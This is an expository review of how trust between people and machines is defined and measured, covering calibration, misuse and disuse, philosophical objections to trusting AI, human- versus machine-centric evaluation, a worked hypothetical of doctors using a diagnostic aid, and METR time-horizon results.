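# Evaluating Trust Between People and Machines

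## What trust in a machine means

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers who study trust in machines examine when people are willing to depend on automated systems and whether those systems deserve that trust. Trust is hard to evaluate partly because what people say can differ from what they do. Suppose a driver says she does not trust her navigation app because it sent her down a closed road last month, but she turns left when it tells her to at the next junction. A questionnaire would classify her as distrustful, while a camera in the car would show her following the app. Neither would show whether turning left was correct.

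*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, describes people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and others who use one they say they don't trust. In one cross-cultural preprint cited in the review, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

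### The chain from machine to outcome

Ordinary speech uses "trust" for several things that an evaluation has to keep apart. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that warrant trust in a system for a given task, whether or not anyone perceives them. For the navigation app, it is how often the routes are open and quick on the roads this driver uses. Perceived trustworthiness is her estimate of those properties. Trust is an attitude, her expectation that the app will help her reach her goal when she cannot be sure it will and stands to lose something if it fails. Reliance is a behaviour, such as turning left because the app's route does. The outcome is the result of that behaviour, such as an early arrival or another closed road. In the standard psychological account, each of these influences the next, but that influence can fail at any step.

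The driver can judge the machine's properties only through cues. People form impressions of competence and character from very little, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Everett and colleagues argue that people extend the same habits to AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, describes a warning system whose false alarms made people respond to its warnings more slowly. Gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect, although the alarm itself had not changed. The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can see how it works, so better information about the machine does not reliably correct their impressions either.

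A person's attitude to a machine depends on temperament and feeling as well as on their estimate of its reliability. Two drivers may agree that the app is right nine times in ten and still differ in how comfortable they are with it. Lee and See quote an operator at a newly computerised plant who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." Some of his unease comes from losing information, but he describes it as a feeling, and he may not have thought the new controls were any worse. Researchers often mix the estimate with the attitude by putting "Do you trust ChatGPT?" and "Is ChatGPT reliable?" in the same scale. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly.

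Trust influences whether people rely on a machine but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because she has no time to switch it on, because setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or because she trusts herself more. People can also act as if they trust when they do not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, and a driver may follow a navigation app she distrusts because she is lost.

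Reliance is only loosely tied to outcome. A good app is sometimes wrong and a bad one is sometimes right, so one successful trip is weak evidence that following the app was sensible. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The harm from a wrong output also depends on whether anyone catches it. Lee and See recount that when the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening.

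### From trusting people to trusting machines

The most influential definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Vulnerability is essential because someone with nothing to lose does not need to trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his staff can predict the punishment, so they will not risk bringing him any.

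Mayer and his co-authors traced trust to three qualities that the trusting person perceives in the other: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be wise to keep quiet about her own mistakes. The model also includes the trusting person's general propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any information about the other party.

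Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) argue in *How and why humans trust* that this model leaves out context. Their meta-analysis covered 338 studies of trust between people. In the experimental studies, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were that person's reputation and how close the two people were, which is not a trait of either person alone.

Lee and See adapted the idea to machines but defined trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. For them, trust is the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person achieve goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They based this choice on a well-known sequence in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour when circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation all affect the later steps, so a researcher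 who defined trust as an intention or a behaviour would record a busy operator as a distrustful one.

They also replaced the three qualities of a person with three kinds of information about a machine, which correspond to them roughly as follows.

| In a person | In a machine | What the user wants to know | For the navigation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What does it do, and how well? | Have its arrival times been accurate? |
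| Integrity | Process | How does it work? | Does it use live traffic data or old averages? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Why did someone build it? | Did its makers have cars in mind, or lorries? |

Benevolence, in the last row, fits machines worst because it is a motive, and Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own. It reflects its designers' intentions, although users may start attributing motives to it once it talks.

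Trust between people also differs in its symmetry, since each person knows the other is forming a view of them and behaves accordingly. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some were told they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, though it was always the same automatic controller. Among participants who believed their partner was human, those who thought others saw them as untrustworthy delegated more. This effect disappeared when participants believed their partner was a machine, and the decision to delegate was more closely tied to trust. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

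Trust in a machine can also develop in a different order from trust in a person. Trust between people tends to begin with predictable behaviour and end, much later, in something like faith. Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, expected trust in machines to follow the same course. But when she and Moray gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, faith came first and a sense of its predictability last. Lee and See interpret this as trust forming around whatever information is available, since a new user often knows a machine's purpose but not its track record. A trust score from the first day of use may therefore reflect the machine's description more than its performance.

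### How well trust fits the machine

For an evaluator the level of trust matters less than its fit. Lee and See separate three aspects of fit.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Suppose a translation tool gets 80 sentences in 100 right. A user who expects about 80 has calibrated trust, a user who expects 98 overtrusts the tool, and a user who expects 40 distrusts it. (Confidence calibration is a different thing, a property of the machine: the match between the confidence it states and how often it is right.)

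Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose one tool gets 95 sentences in 100 right and another gets 65, and a user expects 82 from the first and 78 from the second. Her trust differs by only 4 points between tools whose capability differs by 30. Her average expectation equals the tools' average performance, 80, so she would appear well calibrated in a study that compared only averages.

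Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A car's driver assistance might hold a motorway lane well but park badly. If the owner trusts the car as a whole, her trust has low functional specificity. If she trusts the lane-keeping less once snow covers the markings, her trust has high temporal specificity.

Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal where the two match. This comparison requires measuring both on a common scale. An evaluator can compare the percentage of sentences a user expects to be correct with the percentage that are correct. But a rating of 5 out of 7 for "I trust the system" does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so an evaluator needs some further argument to call it too high.

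Part of any trust score has nothing to do with the machine. In a review also titled *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 101 papers, containing 127 studies from 2002 to 2013, and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which differs with factors such as age and culture. Situational trust depends on the task and its setting. Learned trust comes from experience of the system. The driver may be wary of gadgets in general, warier still when she is late for a flight, and wary of this app because of last month's closed road. Only the last reflects the app's record. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, add that models of this type address a technology's domain only implicitly. Domain does seem to matter. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite,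 respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

The dispositional part of trust can be large. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in which average trust in AI ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people answer questionnaires or in who took part. Still, a company that compared its product's score in one country with a rival's score in another would learn very little about either product.

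Lee and See describe a study in which people with a more trusting disposition caught more of a machine's failures. In that study, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general complacency towards automation and then had them monitor a system of constant reliability. The high-complacency group detected 53.4% of its failures, and the low-complacency group detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. One surprising result cannot establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that people who score high on trusting disposition will be careless.

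### Misuse and disuse

Misuse and disuse are the usual terms for patterns of inappropriate reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced them alongside use and abuse. Use is operators' voluntary switching on or off of automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result, which encourages both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators undermined the potential benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

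Parasuraman and Riley note that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers overlook the base rate, meaning how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 100 of every 100,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks where there is no fault. It will sound for 99 real faults and for 999 of the 99,900 harmless checks, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are genuine. An operator who comes to think that most alarms are false is right, but if she then ignores them all, she will miss nearly every fault the alarm would have caught. Ignoring them can be disastrous even though her perception is accurate, because the right response to a 9% chance of a fault depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

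Misuse and disuse can also occur for reasons unrelated to the operator's attitude. One cause listed in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) is that operators may not recognise that they can choose between the automated and the manual way of doing the job. An evaluator who inferred trust or distrust from such an operator's behaviour alone would be wrong.

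### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think the whole enterprise rests on a mistake. Everett and colleagues quote two slogans from this camp: that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense", and that "people trust people, not technology". Behind the slogans is an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Trust is more than reliance. People rely on a chair, but to trust a friend is also to expect her to act from good will or to honour a commitment.
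2. Only something with motives, or with a grasp of what it owes to others, can act from good will or honour a commitment.
3. AI systems have neither.
4. So nobody can trust an AI system in the proper sense. People can only rely on it.

Ethicists who make this argument often draw on decades of conceptual work on trust, as Freiman (2022) notes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*. They also worry that talk of trustworthy AI treats the system as a responsible party and lets its developers take less responsibility. Everett and colleagues mention seemingly relevant evidence that people in a simulated drone strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. But that experiment compared assistance with no assistance, so it does not show whether the language of trust makes any difference.

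One can resist the argument by denying that trust always involves expecting good will. On Lee and See's definition it does not, since a machine can be expected to help with a goal without wishing anyone well. A defender of the argument will reply that this definition describes only reliance, or at best a belief that reliance will be useful. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering. He sets out what a concept of trust has to do for us, such as distinguishing trust from mere reliance, and considers accounts of trust that extend to non-agents with those requirements in mind. *Keep Trusting* instead defends the notion of trustworthy AI as a way to capture the ethically relevant, value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems.

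Everett and colleagues do not try to refute the argument. They reply that even if it is sound, people may still treat AI systems as social agents that they can trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. People apply social rules to computers and perceive personalities in them. In a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural and sensible sentence, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five.

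This works as a defence of the research programme, because psychologists study attitudes that people have, including confused ones. It even meets a condition in the model of Mayer and colleagues, who restricted their definition to parties "perceived to act and react with volition", since that condition requires only the perception of volition. The sentence test is weaker support than it seems. The moon and the number five do nothing on a person's behalf, so the contrast may show only that people reserve "trust" for things they depend on to do a job. A comparison with a ladder or a set of brakes would be more informative. If "I trust my brakes" sounds just as natural, the finding is compatible with the philosophers' view that such talk describes only reliance.

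### What the dispute changes for measurement

The disagreement matters for questionnaires because many include items about character. One widely used scale contains "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive" alongside "The system is reliable". Another has respondents rate how strongly they believe a system will act in their best interest. A third, the multidimensional measure of trust, has separate parts for performance and morality, and the moral part includes sincerity.

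If respondents shared the philosophers' view, such items would make no sense to them and their answers would probably be close to noise, but they don't look like noise. Everett and colleagues list the internal consistency of the multidimensional measure, a statistic near 1 when answers to related items rise and fall together. It is 0.79 for sincerity and 0.81 for ethicality, which is respectable, though lower than the 0.92 for each of the performance parts. Answers could also be consistent because people who like a system agree with anything favourable about it. Stronger evidence comes from a preprint that compared 20 AI systems. Performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A general liking for a system would not obviously produce that pattern. An evaluator who dropped the moral items would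 therefore lose information about the systems where those items matter most.

The objection does affect how the answers can be used. A rating of reliability can be compared with the number of errors the machine makes. But if the machine has no motives, there is nothing to compare a rating of sincerity with, so calibration is undefined for that part of the scale. The evaluator can define it by choosing a testable stand-in, such as how often a chatbot tells users what they want to hear when the truth is otherwise. Even then, the respondent and the tester may well mean different things by "sincerity".

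Scale builders sometimes avoid the problem by asking about the people who built the machine or what they built it for. One recent scale measures purpose with items such as "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". Everett and colleagues point out that this item concerns what the designers built the machine for and leaves open whether the machine has good intentions. Another questionnaire includes "The developers are trustworthy". Philosophers in this debate need not object to that item, since developers have motives and can keep or break commitments. But it measures trust in a company, and a person may think well of the company and still refuse to let its software drive.

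## Deciding whether to evaluate the person, the machine or the pair

A hospital considering buying software to read chest scans has at least three ways to evaluate trust in it. It could run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and count the errors. It could ask doctors who have tried the software how far they trust it. Or it could record, for each scan, what the software answered, whether the answer was right and what the doctor did with it. These methods can give conflicting results, so the hospital has to decide what it wants to know before it picks a questionnaire or a test set.

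### The human side and the machine side

*A Review on Human-Machine Trust Evaluation* (Gebru, Zeleke and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into two perspectives. The human-centric perspective covers the factors that affect people's trust, the scales used to measure it and methods for calibrating it. The machine-centric perspective covers trustworthy AI, ethical frameworks and the assurances that designers build into a machine, which might include a display of its confidence level for an answer.

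Human-centric evaluation examines how much people trust a machine, why, and how they behave as a result. It uses questionnaires, interviews and records of behaviour. Psychologists and human-factors researchers do most of it, along with product teams who want to know whether people will adopt a system. This kind of evaluation cannot show whether the machine deserves the trust. If people rate a chatbot as more trustworthy after its designers give it a warmer tone, they may really trust it more, but its answers are no more accurate.

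Machine-centric evaluation assesses whether a system performs well, safely and fairly enough to warrant trust. It uses test results, error rates for different groups of people, and documents about how the developers built the system. Its usual users are engineers, auditors and regulators. It cannot show whether people will use the system or notice when it fails.

Communication is hard to assign to either the person or the machine. Gebru and colleagues treat how well a machine conveys information about its work as part of the machine's contribution to proper use. But engineers can verify only that a warning appears and is accurate. Finding out whether a tired radiologist takes it in requires evaluating the radiologist. Liao and Sundar, in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), argue for separating a model's trustworthiness from the way designers communicate it. Designers can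 deliberately manipulate the cues that people use to judge a system. They can also do harm without meaning to, if they design for "ideal users" who assess every piece of information perfectly.

Researchers do not always make clear which of these they are studying. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten gave no definition of trust, and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written for that study, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" and "Overall, how much would you trust an automated system?" The first question measures the perceived trustworthiness of one robot, while the second measures trust in automated systems generally. Part of the problem is that the researchers come from different fields. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary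 perspectives on human-AI team trust*, trace work on trust in teams to organisational psychology, research on groups of software agents, and human-computer interaction, which they say often don't communicate with each other.

Robotics researchers also use this contrast in a second sense. *The dynamic nature of trust* (Rhim, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) describes human-centric research as the study of what shapes people's perceptions of robots, often through user studies, and robot-centric research as work on algorithms and engineering to improve the robot. Its example of a robot-centric trust study is OPTIMo, a model that estimates in near real time how much a person trusts a robot by observing the person's behaviour. In Gebru and colleagues' sense, OPTIMo belongs on the human side because it estimates a person's trust. Even an excellent estimate would not show whether the robot deserved that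 trust. It is safer to classify an evaluation by what it measures than by who or what does the measuring.

### Trusted to do what?

An evaluator who has decided whether to study the person, the machine or the pair still has to say what the machine is supposed to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep a particular contract. A contract can be any useful behaviour that the user expects, such as diagnosing correctly, keeping patients' records private or treating ethnic groups alike. Under this definition, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person trusts the system if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

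Contracts also depend on context. A medical classifier may do well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with unusual features, even though the task looks the same. Evaluators can therefore judge whether a system is trustworthy only after someone has specified the contract and the setting. Jacovi and Miller want developers to state their contracts openly, so that users do not assume one the developer never meant to keep.

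When a model's contract is to be correct, Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust is really about whether the user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Jacovi and Miller compare two models that each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. One answers at random, and the other has a bias that an explanation can reveal. Suppose the second model scores loan applications and is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest.

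### When trust is warranted

A person can also trust a good machine for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so polish may be a fair guide to quality. But if someone made the model worse without changing the interface, this user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

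In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), Miller sets out the four combinations for a given contract.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| The person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

Miller objects that most studies of explanations ask participants to rate their trust and count a higher rating as a success, usually without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. A good explanation of an untrustworthy model should lower trust. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which builds loosely on Jacovi and Miller's account, treats a mismatch between people's trusting actions and the system's trustworthiness as a sign of misplaced trust. Using actions makes the comparison easier to observe, though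 people can act as if they trust a system for other reasons.

The table simplifies the theory behind it. The user with the polished interface and the excellent model would be in the top left cell, even though her trust is unwarranted under the causal definition. Her trust would cause her problems if the next version had the same interface but a worse model.

Jacovi and Miller propose detecting such cases with an experiment in which the researcher measures trust, changes the system's real trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures trust again. They treat how much trust changes as an indication of how much of it was warranted.

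This is a sensible test, but it has two weaknesses. A doctor may trust a model because it performed well in a published trial. If researchers secretly degrade it, her rating will not change until she sees it make mistakes, even though her trust was based on its performance. Participants therefore need enough cases, with feedback, to notice that the model has become worse. The size of the change in rating is also a poor guide by itself. A user whose rating falls from 6 to 1 when accuracy drops from 92% to 90% has reacted to the machine, but far too strongly. Jacovi and Miller themselves say that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

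Participants also need something to lose. Jacovi and Miller sorted the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models' answers, by how long the text takes to read and whether a wrong answer could hurt anyone. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust. In the others, people could easily work out the answer themselves or had no reason to care about it.

### Two attempts to join the sides

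Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an equation that connects a system's technical qualities to a user's trust. It appeared as NISTIR 8332, a draft report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which withdrew it in January 2023. NIST keeps the project's page for historical purposes and describes the work as a foundation for its newer research on measuring user trust. The equation has two parts:

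*trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness*

*perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness*

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each characteristic contributes its pertinence multiplied by its sufficiency. Pertinence is how much the characteristic matters to this user in this situation, as a share of the total. Sufficiency is the characteristic's measured value divided by the risk of the situation, which is rated from 1 to 10.

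Stanton and Jensen compare a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care with a student using a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate, and both users rate the pertinence of accuracy at 9 out of 10. The doctor's nine ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138 (the draft misprints this as 0.12). The student's add up to 44, so the weight is 0.205. The risk is 10 for the doctor and 2 for the student, so sufficiency is 0.09 for the doctor and 0.45 for the student. Multiplying weight by sufficiency gives 0.012 for the doctor and 0.092 for the student, so the same accuracy contributes about seven times as much to the student's trust.

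Trust may plausibly fall as risk rises, but the equation gives implausible results at the extremes. At a risk of 10, even a flawless system scores only 0.1 on every characteristic. No other factor can exceed 1, so the doctor's trust cannot exceed 0.1. If that number is a probability, as Stanton and Jensen assume for illustration, she has at most a one in ten chance of trusting a perfect machine. They present the equation as illustrative and leave open how to rate risk and what scale sufficiency should use.

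The equation has a worse problem when used to evaluate a pair, because it calculates the user's perception of each characteristic directly from the measured value. If the diagnostic system is 90% accurate and the doctor believes it is 99% accurate, the equation still uses 90%. It therefore omits her mistake, which is what an evaluator would most want to find.

That mistake is central to the trustworthiness assessment model that Schlicker and colleagues present in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025). The model connects actual and perceived trustworthiness through cues, and an accurate assessment depends on the cues' relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. Schlicker and Langer based an earlier version, in *Towards Warranted Trust* (2021), partly on Brunswik's lens model, a psychological account of how people use signs they can observe to judge something they cannot.

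Suppose a diagnostic aid makes most of its errors on scans from an old portable scanner. The type of scanner is then a relevant cue. It is available if the interface displays it, and the doctor detects it if she notices the label. She utilises it well if she checks those scans more carefully. Relevance and availability depend on the system, while detection and utilisation depend on the person. This division is more useful to an evaluator than NIST's equation because it helps locate the fault. The designers should change the display if it omits the scanner type, but doctors may need training if they see the label and ignore it.

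### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a diagnostic aid on 1,000 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the aid is right on 92% of them. The doctors who use it rate their trust in it at 5.8 out of 7 on average. They accept 70% of its wrong outputs and 95% of its right ones. When they reject an output, they give the opposite answer.

| | Doctors accept | Doctors reject | Total |
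|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Aid is wrong | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

A machine-centric evaluator sees 92% accuracy. If the hospital required 90%, the aid passes.

An evaluator who has only the questionnaire sees a rating of 5.8 out of 7 and reports that the doctors trust the aid and will probably adopt it. If she divided 5.8 by 7 to compare the rating with the aid's accuracy, she would get 83% and might advise the hospital to encourage more trust.

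Watching behaviour does not help much if the evaluator counts only how often the doctors accept the aid's output. They accept it 93% of the time and it is right 92% of the time, so their reliance looks almost perfect from those averages.

The problem appears only when the evaluator checks each decision against whether the output was correct. The doctors let through 56 of the aid's 80 errors. They correct the other 24, but add 46 new errors by overruling the aid when it was right. The pair therefore makes 102 errors in 1,000 scans, where the aid alone would have made 80. Comparing a machine score with a human score is not enough to evaluate the pair, because the 92% and the 93% are both accurate but neither shows that the pair does worse than the aid alone.

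The hospital may still have good reason to keep the doctors, because a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan, and the 24 errors they caught may have been the dangerous ones. But the doctors' checking is a weaker safeguard than it seemed, and the hospital can review the 56 errors they accepted to look for cues they missed.

### Matching the target to the decision

In procurement, the buyer should evaluate the machine first. The buyer needs test results on its own cases, for the contracts it cares about, because the vendor's figures may come from a different context. User ratings can help predict whether staff will adopt a product, but they are a poor reason to prefer one product to another. If staff will be checking the outputs, a small trial of the pair is worth running before the buyer signs.

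Comparing interface designs requires evaluating the pair. The model usually stays the same from one design to the next, so testing the model alone cannot show which design is better, and people may give a design higher trust ratings because it looks polished. A better design leads people to accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Miller's advice to vary the model's quality helps because a design that raises trust in a good model may raise it just as much in a bad one.

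The evidence needed for safety approval depends on whether a person can intervene before the machine causes harm. If an automatic brake acts before a driver can react, nearly all the evidence has to be about the machine. Machine tests are also the only practical way to look for rare failures, since one that occurs once in 100,000 outputs will probably never appear in a user study of 1,000. But when a developer argues that a system is safe because a person reviews its outputs, the regulator should ask for evidence from the pair. In the invented case, a regulator who assumed that the doctors would catch most of the aid's 80 errors would have expected fewer than 40 to get through.

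## Evaluating the machine

The hospital's diagnostic aid was right on 92% of 1,000 scans. Before calculating that figure, someone had to choose the scans and decide what counted as a right answer and whether anything besides accuracy mattered. In a sound evaluation, the evaluator first states the task and its conditions, then chooses the properties that matter, tests them, and reports the results to the people who will rely on the system.

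### The task and its conditions

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army tested how its Patriot missile defence system handled aircraft. The tests consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not come up in testing. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) recounts that the Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people.

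The Patriot had to hit missiles and avoid firing on friendly aircraft, and its perfect record on the first task was no evidence about the second. Narrow testing only partly explains why it fired on friendly aircraft twice. The operators had time to check the tracks and stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system.

A statement of the task should cover what the system must not do as well as what it must do. For a diagnostic aid, it might read: "The system detects tumours in adult chest scans from this hospital's fixed and portable scanners. A radiologist reviews every answer. The system is not for use on children." The tester can use each clause to decide what to include in the test and what to leave out. The statement will also go out of date, since Razin and Alexander argue that trustworthiness needs continuous assessment. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the old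 results may no longer apply.

NIST uses the same order in a draft guide to testing language models, which it opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Evaluators first define their objectives, then look for benchmarks that meet them. Starting with a popular benchmark is tempting because it is free and comes with other systems' scores.

### Choosing the properties

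Two public lists can help an evaluator check for omissions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST is revising the framework, according to its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), but the 2023 text is still current. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In July 2020 the group added the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

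The table matches the two lists and adds examples of what a tester could measure under each heading.

| NIST characteristic | EU requirement | A tester can measure | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Error rates on realistic cases | How many errors are acceptable |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | How often the system reaches a dangerous state in simulation | Which harms are serious enough to stop deployment |
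| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | The share of attacks that succeed | Which attackers to prepare for |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency | Whether logs and documents exist and are accurate | Whether people have adequate redress |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Whether users can predict outputs after reading an explanation | How much a given user needs to understand |
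| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | How often an attacker can recover personal data | Which uses of the data are legitimate |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Error rates for each group | Which differences are unfair |
| No separate characteristic | Human agency and oversight | How many errors reviewers catch | Which decisions people should keep |
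| No separate characteristic | Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use | Which effects on society count |

The expert group's list is wider, because it includes oversight and effects on people who never use the system. The group also expects trustworthy AI to be lawful. NIST gives its list more structure by making validity and reliability necessary for everything else on it. A hospital that followed NIST would reject an inaccurate aid even if it protected patients' records well.

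Neither list contains a pass mark. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and fairness shows why. Testing can show that the aid misses 35% of tumours in women and 25% in men, but it cannot settle whether that gap is unfair or what the hospital should give up to close it. NIST also warns that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced between demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

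Developers use the ALTAI checklist to assess their own products, so a completed checklist is weak evidence unless test results support the answers.

### Accuracy by kind of case

NIST advises evaluators to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set, to consider false positives and false negatives, and to break down results by data segment where that helps. Suppose the hospital splits its 1,000 scans once by scanner and once by whether the patient had a tumour.

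| Scans | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 800 | 768 | 32 | 96% |
| Portable scanner | 200 | 152 | 48 | 76% |
| Tumour present | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| No tumour | 900 | 850 | 50 | 94% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

The aid misses 30 of 100 tumours. A program that answered "no tumour" every time would miss all 100 and still be right on 90% of the scans, which is all the hospital requires. A sensible requirement would set separate limits for missed tumours and false alarms.

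Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. At a mobile clinic where 60% of scans came from portable scanners, the same aid would be right on about 84% of them all (0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 76), if nothing else about the patients differed.

Splitting the data makes estimates less precise, because each group is smaller than the whole. With 200 portable scans, the 76% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 82%, and splitting those scans again by age and sex would leave groups too small to support useful conclusions. Researchers at NIST have worked on this problem for language models, using the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Their statistical method estimates generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions like those in the benchmark, including ones it doesn't contain. It also estimates how hard each question is, which can help show whether a low score comes from the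 model or from unusually hard questions.

### How often it has to succeed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reports results as a time horizon. Its researchers give a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and fit a curve that relates length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

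Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR's announcement, also gives a horizon of only 27 minutes at 80% success. METR attributes the gap to an unusually flat success curve, since the model did comparatively well on long tasks.

Which model ranks higher can depend on the success rate required. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.5 at 50% success (2 hours 53 minutes) but a longer one at 80% (32 minutes). A programmer who tests every result well might prefer Opus 4.5, because she will catch its failures. Someone who uses the output unchecked needs a success rate much higher than 50% or 80%. If METR's curve for Opus 4.5 kept its shape, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, though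 that is an extrapolation from two points.

These estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and overlapped with the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the suite and put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

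### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

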